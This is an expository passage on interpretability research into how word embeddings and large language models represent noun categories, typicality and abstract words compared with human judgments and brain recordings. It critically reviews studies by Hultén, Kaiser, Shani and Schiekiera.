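Word embeddings recover everyday categories better than they recover how typical each item is of its category. They also match brain responses to abstract nouns, where the division between concrete and abstract words can't contribute to the match. For large language models, some of the most detailed evidence on finer relations uses the models' own answers as the reference, so we can't use it to judge whether those relations match human meaning.

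### The concrete-abstract division

One common broad division of nouns is between concrete words, such as *scissors*, and abstract ones, such as *problem*. In *The neural representation of abstract words may arise through grounding word meaning*, Hultén, van Vliet and colleagues (2021) examined this division in word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. They trained it on 1.5 billion words from Finnish websites and studied the vectors of 118 nouns, half concrete and half abstract.

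On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the abstract words grouped together, apart from the concrete ones. The concrete words matched their six categories only partly, though animals, body parts and words for nature each formed a cluster. The abstract words formed no clear groups among themselves. The researchers expected this, because they had chosen the concrete words from categories that brain damage can impair separately but hadn't chosen the abstract words by category. The map is therefore poor evidence that word2vec lacks finer structure among abstract words.

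The match among concrete words may also be only partial because word2vec and a taxonomy relate words differently. Word2vec places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so it picks up thematic relations, such as the one between *bear* and *zoo*. A taxonomy puts those two words far apart.

The division accounts for little of the variation in the distances, although it is easy to see on the map. Ten people rated how well each noun fitted the category of abstract words, and Hultén and colleagues built an RDM from the differences between the ratings. Its Spearman correlation with the word2vec distances was 0.3, so the ratings explain about 9% (0.3²) of the variation in the ranked distances. If two embeddings each had a division this strong and nothing else in common, their distances would correlate at only about 0.09. The map came from a program that is designed to keep each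 word near its closest neighbours, which can turn a modest difference in distance into a visible gap.

### What a reference made of labels tests

The same 118 nouns show what can go wrong when the reference consists only of labels. Suppose an analyst labeled each noun as *abstract* or as one of the six concrete categories, then built a block-shaped RDM with 0 for pairs that share a label and 1 for all others. The pairs would divide as follows.

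| Kind of pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both abstract | 1,711 |
| Both concrete, same category | 261 |
| Both concrete, different categories | 1,450 |
| One concrete, one abstract | 3,481 |

Of the 1,972 pairs that share a label, 87% consist of two abstract words. A correlation with this RDM would mainly show whether an embedding places abstract words closer to one another than to concrete words, so an embedding could score well without separating animals from buildings.

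Training a model to predict the labels could raise the score further without improving any other relation, because the training only has to pull words with the same label together and push words with different labels apart. The reference treats all pairs with the same label as equally close, so it can't show whether the model still places *dog* nearer to *bear* than to some other animal.

One possible control is to use a graded reference, such as human similarity ratings, and leave out every pair of words that share a label. Any remaining correlation can't come from words with the same label being close together, but it can still come from the broad division between concrete and abstract words. Of the 4,931 pairs that would remain in this example, 71% pair a concrete word with an abstract one. To remove the effect of that division, the analyst would also have to analyse the 1,450 concrete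 pairs separately.

### Brain responses within each half

Hultén and colleagues compared the word2vec distances with distances between the MEG responses of 20 people who read the nouns one at a time. The two sets of distances correlated significantly in several parts of the brain, at times between about 270 and 470 milliseconds after a word appeared. In much of the frontal and temporal cortex, the brain distances also correlated with the abstractness ratings. The match with word2vec in those areas could therefore depend largely on the concrete-abstract division.

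A second analysis gives better evidence of finer agreement. The researchers fitted a regression on 116 of the nouns to predict a word's vector from the brain recordings. They then tested whether the predicted vectors could match the recordings for the two remaining nouns to the correct nouns, and repeated this for every pair. For most participants, accuracy exceeded the threshold for above-chance performance, which was about 60%.

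The concrete-abstract division alone could have produced such a result, because a regression that was always right for a concrete noun paired with an abstract one and guessed for all other pairs would have been 75% accurate. But the researchers found that accuracy was not clearly higher for pairs from different categories than for pairs from the same category, so the categories are unlikely to be the only source of the match. When they analysed concrete and abstract nouns separately, accuracy was slightly higher for the concrete ones. As with the fitted image networks, a regression can extract relations that have little influence on the raw distances.

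Kaiser, Jacobs and Cichy (2022), in *Modelling brain representations of abstract concepts*, removed the concrete-abstract division by using only abstract words. They scanned 19 people with functional MRI while each read 61 abstract German nouns and silently worked them into a story. Each person did this ten times, with a different background story and order of nouns each time. The researchers compared the distances between brain responses to the words with the distances from a word2vec model trained on 45 million German sentences. They didn't fit the model to the brain data.

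The embedding distances between words correlated significantly with the brain distances in the inferior parietal cortex on both sides of the brain. This is direct evidence that an embedding and the brain can represent similar relations among abstract words. The result was not due to a few unusual nouns, and it remained after controls for the words' appearance, sound and frequency.

Emotion explains part of the agreement, at least on the left side of the brain, where the area with a significant correlation shrank from 158 voxels to 36 when Kaiser and colleagues controlled for how pleasant and arousing the nouns were. Pleasant and unpleasant words could form another broad division, this time among abstract nouns. The remaining agreement might also depend on a few groups of nouns, because the researchers chose the nouns to cover a range of themes.

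The researchers also trained word2vec models on smaller parts of the text. A model trained on 100,000 sentences, about 0.2% of the total, still matched the parietal responses, though less closely than the full model. Models trained on fewer sentences did not. Models that learned only from abstract words or only from concrete words matched brain responses about equally well, but the two models' distances correlated at 0.78, so the comparison was unlikely to find a difference.

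### Recovering everyday categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models against human judgments of category membership and typicality. The models, which included Llama, Gemma and Qwen, had 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the tests need access to the embeddings.

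The human data came from three classic psychology studies: Rosch (1973), with 48 items in 8 categories; Rosch (1975), with 552 items in 10 categories; and McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), with 449 items in 18 categories. Participants judged how well items represented their categories, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is.

For each model, the researchers used k-means, a program that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. They set this number to the number of human categories and measured the agreement between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information (AMI):

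AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the information that the clusters give about the categories, E is the average information from random clusters of the same sizes, and H is the information that a perfect match would give. A perfect match scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

In the eight-noun example, the embedding's four closest pairs (such as dog and robin) give one bit of information about the tree's four small categories. A perfect match would give two bits and random pairs would give 1.14 on average, so the AMI is −0.17. Pairing dog with robin scores no higher than pairing dog with hammer. AMI tests one level of the hierarchy, so a broad division affects it less directly than it affects an RSA score.

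Large clusters can still get a moderate AMI from broad groups alone. Suppose an embedding separates 16 equally large categories, each with many items, into a few groups but mixes the categories within each group at random.

| Groups that the embedding separates | Categories in each group | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 |

All the models that Shani and colleagues tested scored above chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words before processing any context, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. If categories were equally large, a model could reach 0.55 by sorting the 8, 10 and 18 categories in the three studies into only about three, four and five groups, though two groups would not be enough. This is an extreme case, but a rough match to every category could produce the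 same average score.

The size of the scores is also uncertain. The paper's detailed table for static embeddings contains no AMI above 0.29, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. However, BERT, a relatively small model from 2018, is among the best in both the table and the text. BERT-large scored 0.60 in its best layer, matching or exceeding models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, which processes the words on both sides of a position, whereas Llama and most other recent language models are decoders, which learn to predict the next token from the text before it.

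The researchers also examined 57 saved training stages of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. This is compatible with the theory of Saxe and colleagues that networks learn broad contrasts first. But the researchers tracked agreement with the categories, not typicality, so they can't tell whether agreement on finer relations came later.

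### Typicality within a category

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If an embedding reflects this, the vector for *robin* should be closer to the vector for *bird* than the vector for *penguin* is. Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, then correlated these similarities with the human typicality ratings. They did this for the static embeddings and for each model's highest-AMI layer. The table shows Spearman correlations for some of the models on the two larger sets of ratings.

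| Model | Static, 1975 ratings | Static, 1978 ratings | Best layer for categories, 1975 ratings | Best layer for categories, 1978 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.35 | 0.44 | one layer only | one layer only |
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.35 | one layer only | one layer only |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| T5-large | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
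| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.03 |

Most of the decoders have correlations below 0.2. Noise in the ratings can't explain why they score lower than word2vec, because all the models are scored against the same ratings and word2vec reaches 0.44 on one set.

In many models, the layer that separates the categories best has a lower typicality correlation than the static embeddings. This would fit a representation that enlarges the differences between categories and loses some of those inside them. The three smaller Phi models and DeBERTa are exceptions on some of the ratings, where that layer has a higher correlation than the static embeddings.

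The paper describes its measure inconsistently, as similarity to the category name in the main text and as similarity to the centre of the category in the table captions. The captions also state that a high human score means a less typical item. Read literally, this would make the positive correlations a sign of disagreement, but the researchers interpret them as agreement. They may have reversed the scale before computing the correlations.

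The correlations also appear to pool items from all categories. For the 552 items from 1975, the tables mark a correlation of 0.084 as significant but not one of 0.082, and the significance threshold for a single list of 552 items falls between those values. Pooling can hide agreement within categories when some category names are closer than others to all their items. *Bird*, for instance, might be closer to every bird than *furniture* is to any piece of furniture. If half the variation in cosine similarity came from such differences between names, and average typicality were the same in every category, a correlation of 0.28 within each category would shrink to 0.20 in the pooled list. Agreement within categories may therefore be higher than the correlations in the table.

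Even a correct typicality correlation tests only part of the fine structure. A category of 55 items has 55 typicality ratings but 1,485 pairs. Two items can be equally typical and still differ greatly, just as two very different animals can be equally far from the animate-inanimate boundary. An embedding could place every item at the right distance from *bird* but in an arbitrary direction, which would give a perfect typicality correlation but meaningless distances between the birds.

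Conversely, an embedding may represent the relations among robins, eagles and penguins correctly but have an unsuitable vector for *bird*, because people use a category's name in different sentences from the names of its members. A low typicality correlation is therefore evidence of a mismatch between items and labels, but the relations among the items may still be correct.

### Why some models capture typicality better

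Shani and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because word2vec and BERT learn representations of words in context, whereas decoders learn to generate text. To check whether training data could explain the difference instead, they compared the few model families that they could match on training data. Encoders again had higher AMI. This supports the idea that the kind of model affects how well it recovers categories, but the comparison didn't test typicality.

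Language models may also miss some fine-grained meaning because they lack visual information. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* compared eight language models and ten vision models with human typicality judgments for 27 concepts. The language models matched the judgments more closely than the vision models did. Combining a language model with a vision model improved the predictions, and so did using CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. Pictures therefore seem to contain information about typicality that the language models lack.

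The two studies agree that CLIP does relatively well. In the tests by Shani and colleagues, its text encoder had the highest static correlation on the 48 items from 1973, at 0.53. But word2vec, which was trained only on text, still scored far above the large decoders, so missing visual information can't be the whole reason for the decoders' low scores.

The language of the test doesn't appear to matter much for typicality. Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian and again found weak correlations. However, they used machine translations and kept the ratings from the English studies, so the weak correlations could reflect the models' errors, differences between the languages, or both.

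### Do models compress meaning too much?

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning more than people do and lose fine distinctions as a result. They scored a set of categories C for n items with a formula in which lower values are better:

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/n) Σ_c Σ_(i in c) ‖eᵢ − ē_c‖²

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. The second is the average squared distance between an item's vector eᵢ and its category's centre ē_c, multiplied by a weight β, which the researchers set to 1. Clusters derived from the models had lower L than the human categories, so the researchers concluded that the models are more efficient and that people keep richer categories.

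This result has a simpler explanation. For a given number of clusters, k-means searches for the clusters that minimize the second term in the model's own embedding. Human categories weren't chosen to fit that embedding, so their second term will nearly always be higher.

For the eight nouns, the embedding's four closest pairs have L = 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 when measured with the embedding's distances, while the tree's four categories have L = 2 + 1 = 3. The values are reversed when we use the tree's distances, and the tree's categories then appear more efficient. Each set of groups has the lower L under its own system's distances, so a lower L doesn't show whether the embedding or the tree has lost more detail. The typicality correlations are better evidence of missing detail because they compare the embeddings with human judgments of individual items.

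### A model's answers as the reference

In their study of 5,000 nouns, Schiekiera and colleagues use each model's own answers as the reference. The correlations therefore measure whether a model's word choices reflect its internal distances, not whether either matches human judgment. A model could score highly even if its internal distances between animals were unusual, as long as its word choices followed them.

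The within-category scores suggest that embeddings do match some fine-grained meaning. Nouns in WordNet's quantity supersense had a forced-choice correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.43 over all nouns. Schiekiera and colleagues plotted ten of the 21 supersenses in order of their forced-choice correlation, and quantity was sixth, so at least five must have a correlation of about 0.50 or more. The remaining supersenses may well have lower values, but the agreement within these five can't come from separating one supersense from another.

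A correlation can rise when the broad divisions no longer contribute. Most random pairs of nouns have little to do with each other, and their distances may differ mainly through noise. Pairs from the same class are more likely to vary in how closely they are related, so there is more real variation for a correlation to measure. The ten plotted classes contain only 6% of the 12.5 million possible pairs, so their scores have little influence on the overall correlation.

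Forced choice had its largest advantage over free association in abstract classes. The difference between their correlations was 0.32 for nouns about cognition, 0.30 for attributes and 0.29 for feelings, compared with 0.15 for plants and animals and 0.10 for food. Free association may measure relations among abstract nouns less well, or the models may associate those nouns with a wider range of words. In either case, the low correlation from free association is weak evidence that the internal vectors lack fine structure in these classes.

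The forced-choice correlation also rose with word frequency, from 0.37 for the least common third of the nouns to 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most common third. The researchers attribute this to more reliable answers about common words. A supersense with many rare nouns might therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

The study used WordNet only to sort the nouns into these broad classes, so each score combines all the levels below them. Testing the taxonomy itself would require comparing the internal distances with the WordNet tree at successive levels below *animal*.

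### Close neighbours and agreement between models

Forced choice's RSA correlation of 0.43 and its neighbour overlap of 20% can't be compared directly, but Schiekiera and colleagues provide a standard for judging both. For each model, they averaged the similarities between nouns over all layers of the other seven models and compared this average with the similarities between the model's own vectors.

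| Reference compared with a model's internal vectors | RSA correlation | Overlap of 5 nearest neighbours | Overlap of 200 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText, an older word embedding | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Forced choice reaches 58% of the other models' RSA correlation but only 39% of their overlap in the five nearest neighbours. By this comparison, a model's answers recover its broader arrangement of nouns better than they recover each noun's closest neighbours.

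The design of the task may explain much of this. For each cue, the lists of 16 words together covered all the other nouns, so the model chose about 610 words per cue. A choice shows that a word was more closely related to the cue than most others in its list, but not whether it was the closest of all or the six-hundredth. The analysis recovers some of the finer order by comparing the whole pattern of choices for two cues, but the task makes few distinctions among close neighbours.

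The internal vectors of different models match each other much more closely, even on neighbours. On average, they share two or three of each noun's five nearest neighbours. Broad classes alone couldn't produce this overlap, because each class contains far more than five nouns. Other models' vectors also have an advantage as a reference, because averaging over seven models and all their layers removes much of what is peculiar to any one model.

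Agreement between models depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the vectors. One method averaged a noun's vectors over 50 natural sentences, while the others put every noun into the same short prompt, such as a question about its meaning. The RSA correlation with the other models was 0.57 with natural sentences and about 0.80 with a fixed prompt. Forced choice varied less, from 0.35 with natural sentences to 0.46 with the prompts from the two word tasks. Two studies of the same models could therefore reach different conclusions about the strength of the shared geometry because they used the nouns in different contexts.

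Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people. BERT's similarities correlated at only 0.11 with the internal vectors of the eight models, all of which are decoders. But in the tests by Shani and colleagues, BERT-large matched human categories at least as well as much larger decoders and had higher static typicality correlations than most of them. The studies used different versions and layers of BERT, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, decoders may share many fine relations with one another that differ from those in human judgments.
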